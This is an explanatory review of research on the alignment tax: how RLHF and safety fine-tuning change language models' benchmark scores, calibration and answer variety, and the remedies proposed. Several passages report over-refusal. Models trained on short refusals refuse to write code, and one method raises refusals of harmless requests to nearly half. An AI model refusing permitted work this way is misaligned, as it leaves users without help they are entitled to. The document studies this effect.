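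Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-3 was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model and its scores still fell. The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. Anthropic's seven benchmarks did not include SQuADv2, DROP or translation, where InstructGPT's scores fell most. But both groups used HellaSwag, on which OpenAI's model got worse when trained without the pretraining text, while Anthropic's large models improved. Their training procedures also differed, and neither study separates the effect of procedure from that of size. Bai and colleagues also mention that people had given their feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the training data may have suited large models better.

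RLHF's gains on benchmarks may come more from making existing ability easier to use than from adding new ability. A base model given only a question has to infer what kind of text should follow, and solved examples make this clear. If RLHF mainly teaches the model what kind of answer to give, its advantage should disappear once the base model has examples, and in Anthropic's tests it did. In programming, a base model with a couple of code examples in its prompt did slightly better than the RLHF model.

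DeepMind's results for Sparrow, a dialogue model, fit this reading. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022) compared RLHF with a baseline model that already had a prompt telling it how to behave in a dialogue. RLHF lowered scores only negligibly on MMLU's exam questions and not at all on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. A developer who would otherwise deploy a well-prompted base model should expect a smaller capability gain from RLHF than the comparison with an unprompted one suggests.

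### Averaging the weights

Mixing in pretraining text requires access to that text, which outsiders often don't have. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, compared remedies that work without it. They first fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on conversations. Then they repeatedly had it write several answers to each prompt and trained it on the ones a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation steadily declined. Common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined too.

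The remedies included stopping early, penalising changes to the model's parameters, restricting training to a small set of added parameters, and penalising changes to the model's outputs. All of them reduced the tax but also gave up some of the reward. A fair comparison therefore measures how much reward each one keeps for a given loss of capability. A method's Pareto frontier is the set of options in which neither reward nor capability can improve without a loss in the other.

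Nearly every remedy did worse on this comparison than simple averaging. If θ₀ stands for the model's parameters before RLHF and θ₁ for its parameters afterwards, the averaged model has the parameters

(1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

where α lies between 0 and 1. The developer chooses α to decide how much of the RLHF to keep. No further training is necessary, and the averaged model costs no more to run than either of the two it came from.

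It is surprising that averaging two models' parameters produces a working model, let alone a good one. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different features of the text, and that the average can use both sets where the tasks share features. This should apply most to the lower layers, which do the early processing of words, and averaging only those layers did improve both the reward and the benchmark scores. They then chose a separate α for each part of the network and got a better frontier, a result they confirmed on the larger Mistral-7B. Their theory covers a simplified classifier, though, so for language models it is more of an intuition than a proof.

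They also tried mixing in pretraining text, since OpenLLaMA's is public. Averaging did better on two of three benchmarks, even when there was four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. That may be too little text for a fair test. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every RLHF episode, and reported that with only four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text. A developer with its own pretraining data could reasonably try both methods.

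Another approach is to mix the models' outputs. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) describes an earlier method, DeRa, which runs both models and combines their predictions at every step. This roughly doubles decoding time and memory. The paper's own version gets both sets of predictions from one model by training a copy of its bottom layer, but it still needs extra memory and produces text more slowly. Mixing outputs lets the user change the strength of alignment for each request. Averaged parameters are fixed once the developer has chosen α, but they require no extra time or memory to produce an answer.

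### Confidence without accuracy

The early studies mostly counted correct answers. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) argue in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* that this misses a large part of the tax, which is lost calibration. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident, so its user knows when to check its work. The researchers compared base models with the finished versions their developers released, and found that the finished versions had lost most of their calibration.

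They measured this with expected calibration error (ECE). The calculation sorts a model's answers into groups by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₖ/*N*) |accuracyₖ − confidenceₖ|

where *n*ₖ is the number of answers in group *k* and *N* is the total. A model that is 90% confident in every answer but gets only 40% right has an ECE of 0.5. The figures below are for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

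| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Finished accuracy (%) | Base ECE | Finished ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 29.8 | 0.02 | 0.64 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 39.8 | 0.02 | 0.53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 47.8 | 0.04 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 32.8 | 0.04 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 43.1 | 0.06 | 0.45 |

Accuracy changed by less than three points in either direction, but calibration error rose at least sevenfold in every model as the models became much more certain of their answers. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the Gemma models' average confidence rose from around 40% to over 90%.

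This confidence is the probability that a model assigns to its answer. A model could sound unsure and still assign almost all of its probability to one option. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged too much in its wording, probably because they had told the contractors to reward humility. For example, it did not give a definite answer when asked what happens when somebody fires a cannonball at a pumpkin.

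The comparison also covers everything Google and Alibaba did to these models after pretraining, so it can't show how much of the damage came from preference training rather than other fine-tuning.

### What averaging gives back, and what it takes away

Hu and colleagues' remedy resembles Lin and colleagues', but they averaged the base model with the finished one, whereas Lin and colleagues started from a model that had already learned to follow instructions. They mostly used a version of averaging that moves along an arc between the two sets of parameters instead of a straight line. The weight λ is 0 for the pure base model and 1 for the pure finished model. For Gemma-3-12B, the results were:

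| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | Following instructions (IFEval, %) | Avoiding toxic content (ToxiGen, higher is safer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.4 | 0.02 | 19.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.27 | 47.5 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.35 | 55.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.43 | 76.2 | 58.2 |
| 1 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 77.1 | 86.4 |

On MMLU-Pro alone, the halfway model appears to have no drawback, since it is more accurate than either parent and has half the calibration error of the finished one. Hu and colleagues found similar points for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. They chose the best λ using the test scores, which slightly inflates the result, but accuracy changed smoothly with λ for the larger models, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

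The last two columns show that averaging removed much of the benefit of alignment along with the tax. At λ = 0.5, the model keeps about half of the improvement in following instructions and practically none of the improvement in safety. Even at λ = 0.9, where it follows instructions almost as well as the finished model, it loses about two thirds of the ToxiGen improvement. Qwen2.5-7B did worse still, with its score falling from 82.8 to 58.1 at λ = 0.9, which is below the base model's 60.3.

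Hu and colleagues warn developers to test merged models thoroughly for safety, but they also write that no merged model is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures don't quite support this, since every Qwen merge they tested scored 1 to 2.5 points below its base model on ToxiGen. The more important comparison for a developer is with the finished model it would otherwise release, and merged models are much less safe than that.

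A developer who only wants better-calibrated probabilities can use a less drastic method called temperature scaling. It rescales the model's confidence by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of questions with known answers. Hu and colleagues object that it needs such a set for each task, can't make the model more accurate, and doesn't improve open-ended writing. But it doesn't change the model's parameters, so it doesn't undo the safety training.

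### Less varied answers

A model that is overconfident in a single answer also gives less varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly. Bai and colleagues noticed in 2022 that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs. For instance, their RLHF models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary ones to complete a sentence such as "The CEO was a" with a gendered word.

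Hu and colleagues measured variety with NoveltyBench, a set of open-ended prompts that scores how many distinct ideas a model produces and how useful they are. The post-trained version of Gemma-3-12B gave repetitive answers and the base model gave unfocused ones, while some averaged models scored well on both variety and usefulness. Hu and colleagues also used SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of a group's answers to a question. The base model scored 7.7, the post-trained model 18.2 and the best averaged model 20.4. Post-training more than doubled the score and averaging added only about two points, so SimBench is weak evidence that post-training destroys a model's ability to predict how people's answers differ.

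A loss of variety also raises the tax in inference compute, because further attempts can recover a lost score only if they differ from the first. A model whose answers vary less can match its baseline's score on one attempt and still fall behind on ten. Hu and colleagues make the same point about self-consistency, a technique that samples many answers and takes the most common one: an overconfident model that is wrong will tend to give the same wrong answer every time.

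Training on human preferences doesn't always hurt a model that gets many attempts at a problem. Bai and colleagues worried that narrower outputs would hurt their 52-billion-parameter programming model in this setting. They tried ten combinations of sampling settings for both the RLHF model and its baseline, then compared the best results. The RLHF model solved more problems at every number of attempts they tested, up to 100. Researchers who report a tax in inference compute should run this kind of test rather than assume that further attempts are independent.

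### Is a more helpful model a safer one?

The best-known example of a negative tax is that human judges preferred the outputs of the smallest InstructGPT to those of the far larger GPT-3. The judges were contractors hired by OpenAI, though they are often described as users, and they compared responses to prompts that customers had written. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not merely learned one group's tastes.

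The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 had a prompt carefully chosen to help it follow instructions. As with Anthropic's benchmarks, part of the benefit was that the trained model needed less help to use its abilities, but a large advantage remained.

The contractors mostly judged helpfulness. During training, OpenAI prioritized helping the user even when a request was harmful, and InstructGPT would offer tips on stealing from a grocery store. When told to be biased and offensive, the largest version produced more toxic text than GPT-3, with an average toxicity score of 0.40 against 0.29. The contractors' preference is therefore no evidence that a model can be trained to refuse dangerous requests without losing capability.

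Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A preference model trained only on judgements of helpfulness did much worse than chance at predicting which answer people considered less harmful, and the reverse was also true. The conflict was weaker in larger models. When the researchers gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a preference model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. A larger model is presumably better at telling dangerous requests from ordinary ones, so it can learn to refuse the dangerous ones without becoming evasive about the rest.

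### Rewarding the steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI later claimed a negative tax for a different kind of feedback. They compared two ways of training a reward model to judge solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on whether the final answer is right, while process supervision trains it on people's ratings of each reasoning step as good or bad.

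A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. The process-supervised model picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and the outcome-supervised one for 72.4%. Choosing the most common answer instead was correct for 69.6%. The two reward models had been trained on different sets of solutions, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment with identical solutions, using a large reward model in place of human markers, and feedback on the steps again gave better results.

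Process supervision is plausibly safer than outcome supervision because it rewards reasoning that people have checked and approved, whereas outcome supervision can reward a model for reaching the right answer by bad reasoning. In the experiment, process supervision also improved capability, but the experiment covered only mathematics, and the researchers acknowledged that they didn't know how far the result would extend to other subjects. The method also has a considerable development tax, because people had to label about 800,000 individual steps.

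Later practice gives some reason to doubt that process supervision is both safer and better overall, since competition alone should then have spread it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) describes it as one of the approaches that had not worked for training the company's reasoning model. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was correct, and considered the benefits too small for the extra compute in large-scale reinforcement learning. It mainly rewarded correct final answers instead. Evidently a method can have a negative performance tax and still require more compute, and developers weigh both when deciding whether to use it.

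### Should researchers look for negative taxes?

AE Studio (2024), a company that does alignment research, argued in *The case for a negative alignment tax* that researchers had been too quick to assume that safety must make AI less competitive. It saw the record of language models as evidence against that assumption and urged researchers to look for neglected methods that make a system both safer and more capable. Such methods are attractive because nobody needs to persuade or compel developers to use them. Bai and colleagues similarly concluded from their own results that there was little reason to deploy models without alignment training.

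One objection to training on human preferences is that a method that makes AI more capable also brings dangerous AI closer. Ouyang and colleagues' results could support this objection. They reported that RLHF made models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did, and that spending more on alignment was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger models. A company with no interest in safety would find these results as persuasive as a company that cared about it. If the method makes models much more useful but only slightly safer, the world may end up with less time to solve the harder problems.

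Christiano (2023) replied to this criticism in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF had sped up AI only modestly, because developers would soon have found another way to make their models useful. He also argued that holding it back would have left people underestimating what existing models could do, so progress might have been slower at first and more abrupt later. His third argument was that researchers needed a simple method that worked before they could study where it fails. The dispute is therefore mostly about how long developers would have taken to get the same benefit without the safety researchers' help. The objection is weaker the shorter that time is, so it is much stronger against a technique that nobody else was likely to discover.

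### Safety scores that measure capability

The evidence for negative taxes also has a problem. If a safety benchmark partly measures general ability, any method that makes a model smarter will appear to make it safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how common this is in *Safetywashing*. They used principal component analysis to combine each model's scores on ordinary capability benchmarks into a single capability score. Then they calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with that capability score across many models.

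Scores on many of the safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and some tests of ethical knowledge, correlated closely with capability. Scores on others did not, including tests of whether a model can be talked out of its refusals. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" to present such capability gains as progress in safety. They recommend that researchers report how closely each safety benchmark correlates with capability, and concentrate on problems that don't go away as models become more capable.

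All three of the 2022 RLHF studies used TruthfulQA. Its creators had chosen questions on which larger models did worse, so it seemed to measure something other than capability. But among the later models that Ren and colleagues examined, the more capable ones scored higher, so an improvement on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that RLHF made a model honest. Calibration error is less closely tied to capability. Between Gemma's smallest and largest base models, accuracy on MMLU-Pro rises from 11% to 49% while calibration error stays between 0.02 and 0.07.

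One reply is that a correlation across models doesn't show what a particular method does. Larger models may score better on a safety test for reasons unrelated to RLHF, and RLHF may still raise a model's score without changing its capability. Researchers can check this by comparing equally capable models with and without the method. Another reply is that users benefit from a model that makes fewer false claims, whatever the reason. Ren and colleagues' argument allows for that, because it concerns where safety researchers spend their effort. If ordinary progress will improve a score anyway, developers already have good reason to fund that progress.

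## Why does safety training weaken reasoning, and can the loss be avoided?

The losses from RLHF were mostly small and easy to repair. Safety training has done more damage to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In one experiment, about ten minutes of training on refusals halved a model's average score on mathematics and science. Later methods avoid most of this kind of loss on small open models, although some give up part of the safety gain or make the model refuse more harmless requests.

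### A tax of 31 points

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simplified version of how developers make a reasoning model: they train an ordinary model to reason, then fine-tune it to refuse harmful requests. The study used three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models (s1.1, LIMO and a DeepSeek model) that other groups had built from the same Qwen model.

They fine-tuned each model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, passing through the set five times. In DirectRefusal, a dataset they made, every refusal follows the same one-line thought, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, an existing dataset, the refusals follow long reasoning about the request. The harmful score is the percentage of 1,000 new harmful questions that a model answered harmfully, according to an automatic moderator.

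| Model | GPQA accuracy before (%) | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain | Harmful score before (%) | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

s1.1's average over three mathematics tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5% after safety training with DirectRefusal, and to 56.3% with SafeChain. The original Qwen model had averaged 40.8%, so DirectRefusal left the model worse at mathematics than it was before it learned to reason. But learning to reason had also raised the harmful score from 16.7 to 60.4, so much of the safety training went into repairing that damage.

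The DirectRefusal losses are too large to be chance, but the SafeChain results are less clear. DeepSeek's one-point loss on GPQA amounts to two questions if the test had its usual 198 questions, and s1.1's ten-point loss on AIME, a mathematics competition, is three problems out of 30. LIMO lost eight points on GPQA without becoming safer.

### Why might short refusals damage long reasoning?

Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce the text in its training examples. Every DirectRefusal example contains the same short thought, and none shows the model working through an ordinary problem. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the model stop thinking early or refuse whatever the question is, and the loss doesn't rise if the model also does this on mathematics problems. Training may also change parameters that reasoning depends on.

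This explanation is plausible, but Huang and colleagues did not test it. They showed that accuracy fell, and that it fell less with SafeChain's longer reasoning. The two datasets also differed in how much safety they taught, so the length of the examples may not be the cause. Other research has not settled the question either, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites a study in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better trade-off.

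Huang and colleagues offered a different conjecture, that training examples weaken reasoning less when they resemble the model's own writing. SafeChain's text came from a larger DeepSeek model, and the DeepSeek model in the experiment lost the least accuracy. But that model's harmful score fell by only 8.6 points, compared with 29.6 for s1.1, so it may have lost less accuracy simply because the training changed it less.

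Some of the lost accuracy may come from refusals rather than lost ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, noticed that models trained on DirectRefusal often refused to write code. A common coding test had hidden these refusals by starting each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script, which pushed the model to write one. The same sentence made reasoning models skip their thinking. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the added sentence explains why the SafeChain paper reported better coding scores after safety training.

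A developer may be able to correct needless refusals with some harmless examples, whereas lost reasoning ability may need more reasoning training. Accuracy scores alone can't show which problem a model has.

### Changing fewer directions

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's remedy was to restrict what safety training could change. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by matrices of parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes such a matrix, *W*, and adds a product of two much smaller ones:

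*W*′ = *W* + (α/*r*)*BA*

Here *B* has *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows, *r* is the rank, and α sets the scale. At rank 1, the change to a 5,000-by-5,000 matrix depends on 10,000 adjustable numbers instead of 25 million. The change can only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the output, whatever the input.

This should be enough if refusing is a simple behaviour, and earlier research had found that refusal depends on one or a few directions in a model's internal activity. Full fine-tuning altered far more directions, with an effective number of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers of a 14-billion-parameter model.

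Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained three DeepSeek reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. With LoRA, the models became about as safe as with full fine-tuning but lost less capability, keeping most of their accuracy in mathematics, science and programming. The 14-billion-parameter model lost a little in programming and the 8-billion model a little in mathematics, while the 7-billion model improved slightly. A LoRA rank of 1 did as well as higher ranks. Exact comparisons are difficult because the results appear only in graphs. The safety tests contained only plain harmful requests, without jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

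The researchers also analysed a simplified linear model. If *C* is the loss of a model with none of the original ability, the loss after LoRA is at most about

*C* × (excess rank)/(effective dimension of the original ability)

The excess rank is how far *r* exceeds the rank the new task needs. With an excess of 3, an ability spread over 118 directions loses at most about 2.5% of *C*, while one spread over 15 could lose 20%. On this account, safety training with LoRA does little harm to reasoning because reasoning is spread over many directions, while learning to refuse requires only a low rank. However, nobody has measured how many directions reasoning uses, and the proof assumes that the two tasks depend on separate features of the input.

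The theory predicts that LoRA will work less well when the ability being protected is simpler. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a poor trade-off on a small model trained to follow instructions but not to reason, though its size and the tests used also differed. Sun and colleagues had mixed results with LoRA on larger models of that kind. Qwen2.5-7B scored 51.4 on instruction-following after fine-tuning on safety examples with LoRA, compared with 57.3 after full fine-tuning. When they added a second stage of training to Llama-3.1-8B, its GPQA score fell from 22.9% to 10.3%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model probably often failed to give a valid answer.

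### Removing part of each update

LoRA limits the number of directions in which training can change the parameters, but it doesn't exclude directions that matter for other abilities. Gradient projection does this by removing the part of each safety training step that would affect those abilities. To take a step, the program calculates a gradient, which shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the loss, and then moves the parameters so that the loss falls.

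Suppose a model has two parameters. The step that improves safety fastest is **s** = (3, 1), and the loss on general tasks rises fastest in the direction **g** = (1, 1). To see how far the step goes in that direction, multiply the matching entries and add them: **s**·**g** = 3 + 1 = 4. The part of **s** that lies along **g** is

(**s**·**g** / **g**·**g**) **g** = (4/2)(1, 1) = (2, 2)

Subtracting it from **s** leaves (1, −1). Since (1, −1)·**g** = 0, a small step in this direction leaves general performance almost unchanged.

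The projected step also improves safety less. The original step improves safety in proportion to **s**·**s** = 10, and the projected step in proportion to **s**·(1, −1) = 2, a fifth as much. Further steps may make up the difference. If the two directions were identical, projection would leave nothing, and the model could not become safer this way.

### Treating the loss as forgetting

Sun and colleagues call their version orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). They attribute only part of the tax to catastrophic forgetting between successive training stages.

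OGPSA calculates gradients on small samples of general tasks. The main experiments used one sample for helpfulness and one for truthfulness. It then subtracts from each safety gradient any component along the directions of these gradients. The directions shift as the model changes, so OGPSA recalculates them every 5 or 30 steps, depending on the kind of training. 100 or 200 examples per direction were enough.

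The table shows results from training Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of better and worse answers. This is the experiment in which mixing in general-purpose data cancelled nearly all of the safety gain.

| Method | Resisting harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 56.6 | 67.3 |
| Ordinary training | 97.7 | 41.2 |
| With general-purpose data | 57.3 | 64.5 |
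| With weight averaging | 73.2 | 63.4 |
| With LoRA | 87.4 | 59.0 |
| With OGPSA | 85.9 | 63.8 |

OGPSA kept about as much instruction-following ability as averaging or data mixing and produced a much safer model. Compared with ordinary training, it lost 12 points of safety but recovered 23 points of instruction following. With the same kind of training on Qwen2.5-7B, OGPSA scored higher than ordinary training on all four safety tests, and other abilities changed little or improved. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on written examples instead, OGPSA again lost some safety, with StrongREJECT falling from 90.5 to 87.4. OGPSA therefore lowers the alignment tax at equal safety in some runs, and in others it trades safety for capability at a better rate than the alternatives.

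OGPSA also protects only the abilities that developers think to sample. Qwen kept its factual knowledge but followed instructions less well when truthfulness was the only protected direction, and it lost much of that knowledge when only helpfulness was protected. An older projection method, GPM, scored close to OGPSA on StrongREJECT (86.7) and instruction following (61.9, against OGPSA's 63.0), but it didn't protect factual knowledge.

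### Leaving the outputs unchanged

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect a layer's outputs instead. Their method, NSPO, runs 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and records the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix *K*. If a safety update Δ satisfies Δ*K* = 0, then

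(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*

and the layer produces the same output as before for those inputs. Such updates form the null space. The earlier vectors also illustrate this. If general tasks always give a unit with two parameters the input (1, 1), changing its parameters by (3, 1) raises its output by 4, but changing them by (1, −1) leaves the output alone.

Real inputs use every direction at least slightly, so NSPO treats a direction as free if the recorded inputs hardly use it. The protection is therefore approximate. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of recorded examples from 500 to 2,000, general ability improved but safety declined, because fewer directions counted as free.

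They applied the method to reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether each answer was safe. On Qwen2.5-7B, the most useful comparison is with W-DOOR, an earlier method that achieved similar safety:

| Test | Before | W-DOOR | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench (%) | 13.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench (%) | 41.9 | 15.0 | 19.5 |
| Harmful answers, ALERT (%) | 8.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
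| School mathematics, GSM8K (%) | 81.7 | 57.9 | 82.0 |
| Competition mathematics, MATH (%) | 74.8 | 37.2 | 75.1 |

W-DOOR halved the model's score on competition mathematics, while NSPO left it intact. This is good evidence that similar safety can be achieved with a lower tax. It also counts against the definition in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which says that fine-tuning on safety data "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. However, NSPO lowered Llama-3-8B's score on a test of instruction following by about three points.

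NSPO's gain depends on its constraint as well as on reinforcement learning. Without any constraint, the same training made the models safe but damaged their general abilities. The usual penalty for drifting from the original model prevented most of that damage but also much of the safety improvement. For Qwen, an NSPO training step took 8% longer than an unconstrained step and 21% less time than one with the penalty. But none of the 14 benchmarks in the main comparison was designed to detect over-refusal, so NSPO may have increased it unnoticed.

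### Rewarding the model for reasoning about safety

The papers that introduced OGPSA and NSPO tested them on ordinary instruction-following models. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which came from a different group than OGPSA, combined projection with training meant for reasoning models.

The training begins with 100 examples in which a model considers whether a request is harmful before refusing. Reinforcement learning follows, on problems of moderate difficulty for the model. Responses to harmful requests are rewarded for four things: assessing the danger explicitly, keeping harmful content out of both the reasoning and the answer, giving an answer that agrees with the reasoning, and offering constructive advice with the refusal. The researchers call these rewards verifiable, but GPT-4o assigns them using written guidelines. This is a weaker check than those used for code and mathematics,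 where the training runs the program or compares the numerical answer.

SAVeR² mixes these mathematics and programming problems into the safety training. It projects a safety step only if the step would make reasoning worse. If **g** in the earlier example were (−1, −1), the step (3, 1) would help general performance, so SAVeR² would leave it unchanged. OGPSA would still reduce it to (1, −1).

| DeepSeek reasoning model | Average safety before | After SAVeR² | Average capability before | After SAVeR² |
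|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

Sun, Liu and colleagues claim to have effectively eliminated the tax. The average scores nearly support this, but the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%, a loss of ten problems out of 166. Their proof is also narrower than the claim. Projection cancels the linear effect of each training step on reasoning, but small errors remain because the loss function is curved, and these can accumulate. The proof limits the total error without ruling it out, and it covers only the reasoning problems used in training.

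Much of the preserved ability may come from practising the reasoning problems during training. Removing the projection from the 7-billion-parameter model's training lowered its MATH-500 score from 93.1% to 90.6% and its LiveCodeBench score by about one point. Leaving out the reasoning problems lowered the MATH-500 score by the same amount and the LiveCodeBench score by 3.6 points.

Over-refusal is the larger concern. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. After SAVeR² training, it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training included harmless examples. The main safety scores match those of the version trained without such examples, so the high averages in the table appear to belong to a model that refused nearly half of these requests. Including harmless examples lowered the safety score on two tests from 99.0 to 96.1. That version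 still refused fewer harmless requests and scored higher on safety than STAR-1, an earlier method that refused 35% and scored 94.3.

### Comparing the remedies

No single experiment compares all four methods, and even the same model's starting score differs between papers. Qwen2.5-7B starts at 71.7% on MMLU in the NSPO experiments and at 73.5% in the OGPSA experiments. It is therefore fairer to compare each method with the alternative from the same experiments that came closest to it in safety.

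| Method and model | Closest alternative | Safety: method / alternative | Capability: method / alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, reasoning models with 7–14 billion parameters | Full fine-tuning | About equal | Higher with LoRA |
| OGPSA, Llama-3.1-8B | LoRA | 85.9 / 87.4 | 63.8 / 59.0 (instructions) |
| NSPO, Qwen2.5-7B | W-DOOR | 80.5 / 85.0 (SORRY-Bench, safe answers) | 75.1 / 37.2 (MATH) |
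| SAVeR², 7-billion reasoning model | Reinforcement learning with a single safety reward | 92.8 / 83.5 | 64.8 / 62.1 |

LoRA is the natural first method for a developer with a reasoning model to try, because it takes little compute and needs no general-purpose data. SAVeR² has had more extensive safety tests, including jailbreaks, but its training is far more elaborate. NSPO has the clearest numerical advantage over a method of similar safety, but that result comes from a model that doesn't write long chains of thought, so it doesn't establish whether NSPO would have prevented the losses Huang and colleagues found.

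Nearly all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, well below the frontier. The exception is a SAVeR² run on DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and dates from January 2025. The share of safe answers on one test rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose reasoning also handled the danger properly rose from 38% to 73%. MMLU accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.3%, which means about 10% more errors. The paper compares the result with only the finished versions of Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without versions from before safety training, the comparison can't show how much capability those models lost to it.

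## Is part of the tax unavoidable?

Even the best methods for protecting a model's abilities during safety training lower its scores on some tests by a few points. Better techniques might recover those points, or safety might unavoidably conflict with some capabilities. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, proposes a geometric theory for telling these two cases apart. The theory defines "unavoidable" precisely, but Young reports no experiments, and the theory's main measure of the tax can't distinguish a loss of capability from a gain.

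### Safety and capability as directions

As a language model processes a prompt, each layer represents the text as a list of *d* numbers, often several thousand, which can be treated as a point in *d*-dimensional space. Young assumes that safety and each capability correspond to directions in this space. Moving the point in one direction might make the model more likely to refuse, and in another, better at arithmetic. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis, and refusal is its best-supported case.

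The theory describes one layer at a time. The safety direction **v** is an arrow of length 1. The capability direction **c** is another, pointing the way in which the score for that capability rises fastest. Alignment training shifts the representation by **δ**, whose length can't exceed a budget *B*. The budget stands for the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting point during RLHF. The safety gain and the capability change are then

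Δ*S* = **v**·**δ** and Δ*C* = **c**·**δ**

With several capabilities, their directions span a capability subspace. The tax rate τ is the squared length of the projection of **v** onto that subspace, so it lies between 0 and 1. If a developer allows no change in any capability, the largest possible safety gain is *B*√(1 − τ).

For a single capability at an angle α to safety, τ is cos²α, and the largest safety gain for a given change in capability is

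Δ*S* = Δ*C* cos α + sin α √(*B*² − Δ*C*²)

The first term is the change in safety that comes with the change in capability. The second is the safety gained by using the rest of the budget at right angles to the capability direction. This curve is the Pareto frontier, and Young proves that every point on it can be reached by some shift.

### Two angles with the same tax rate

Take *B* = 1 and compare two angles.

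| | α = 120° | α = 60° |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rate τ | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Largest safety gain with capability unchanged | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Capability change at the full safety gain of 1 | −0.5 | +0.5 |

At 120°, safety and capability conflict. A developer can get 87% of the possible safety gain without losing capability, but getting the remaining 13% lowers capability by 0.5. The capability lost per unit of added safety also grows. The first 0.25 of the loss raises the safety gain to 0.96, which is nearly three quarters of the way from 0.87 to the maximum. At 60°, the full safety gain raises capability by 0.5, which is a negative tax. Yet τ is the same in both cases, because squaring removes the sign.

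Young's verbal descriptions have this problem. Young writes that at τ = 1 any safety gain requires a loss of capability, and that at α = 0 the trade-off is "linear and unavoidable". But at α = 0 the equation becomes Δ*S* = Δ*C*, so safety and capability rise together. The description fits α = 180°, where Δ*S* = −Δ*C*. τ = 1 does imply that any safety gain changes at least one capability.

The sign also matters for Young's main practical proposal, in which a developer would find the safety and capability directions before any alignment training, calculate τ for each task, and expect the tasks with the highest τ to lose most. On Young's own equations, a task with a cosine of −0.5 loses and one with +0.5 gains, so the developer should record the cosine itself. The developer also needs to know how steeply each score responds to a shift, because one task could lose one point and another ten points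 at the same angle. Giving every arrow a length of 1 discards that information.

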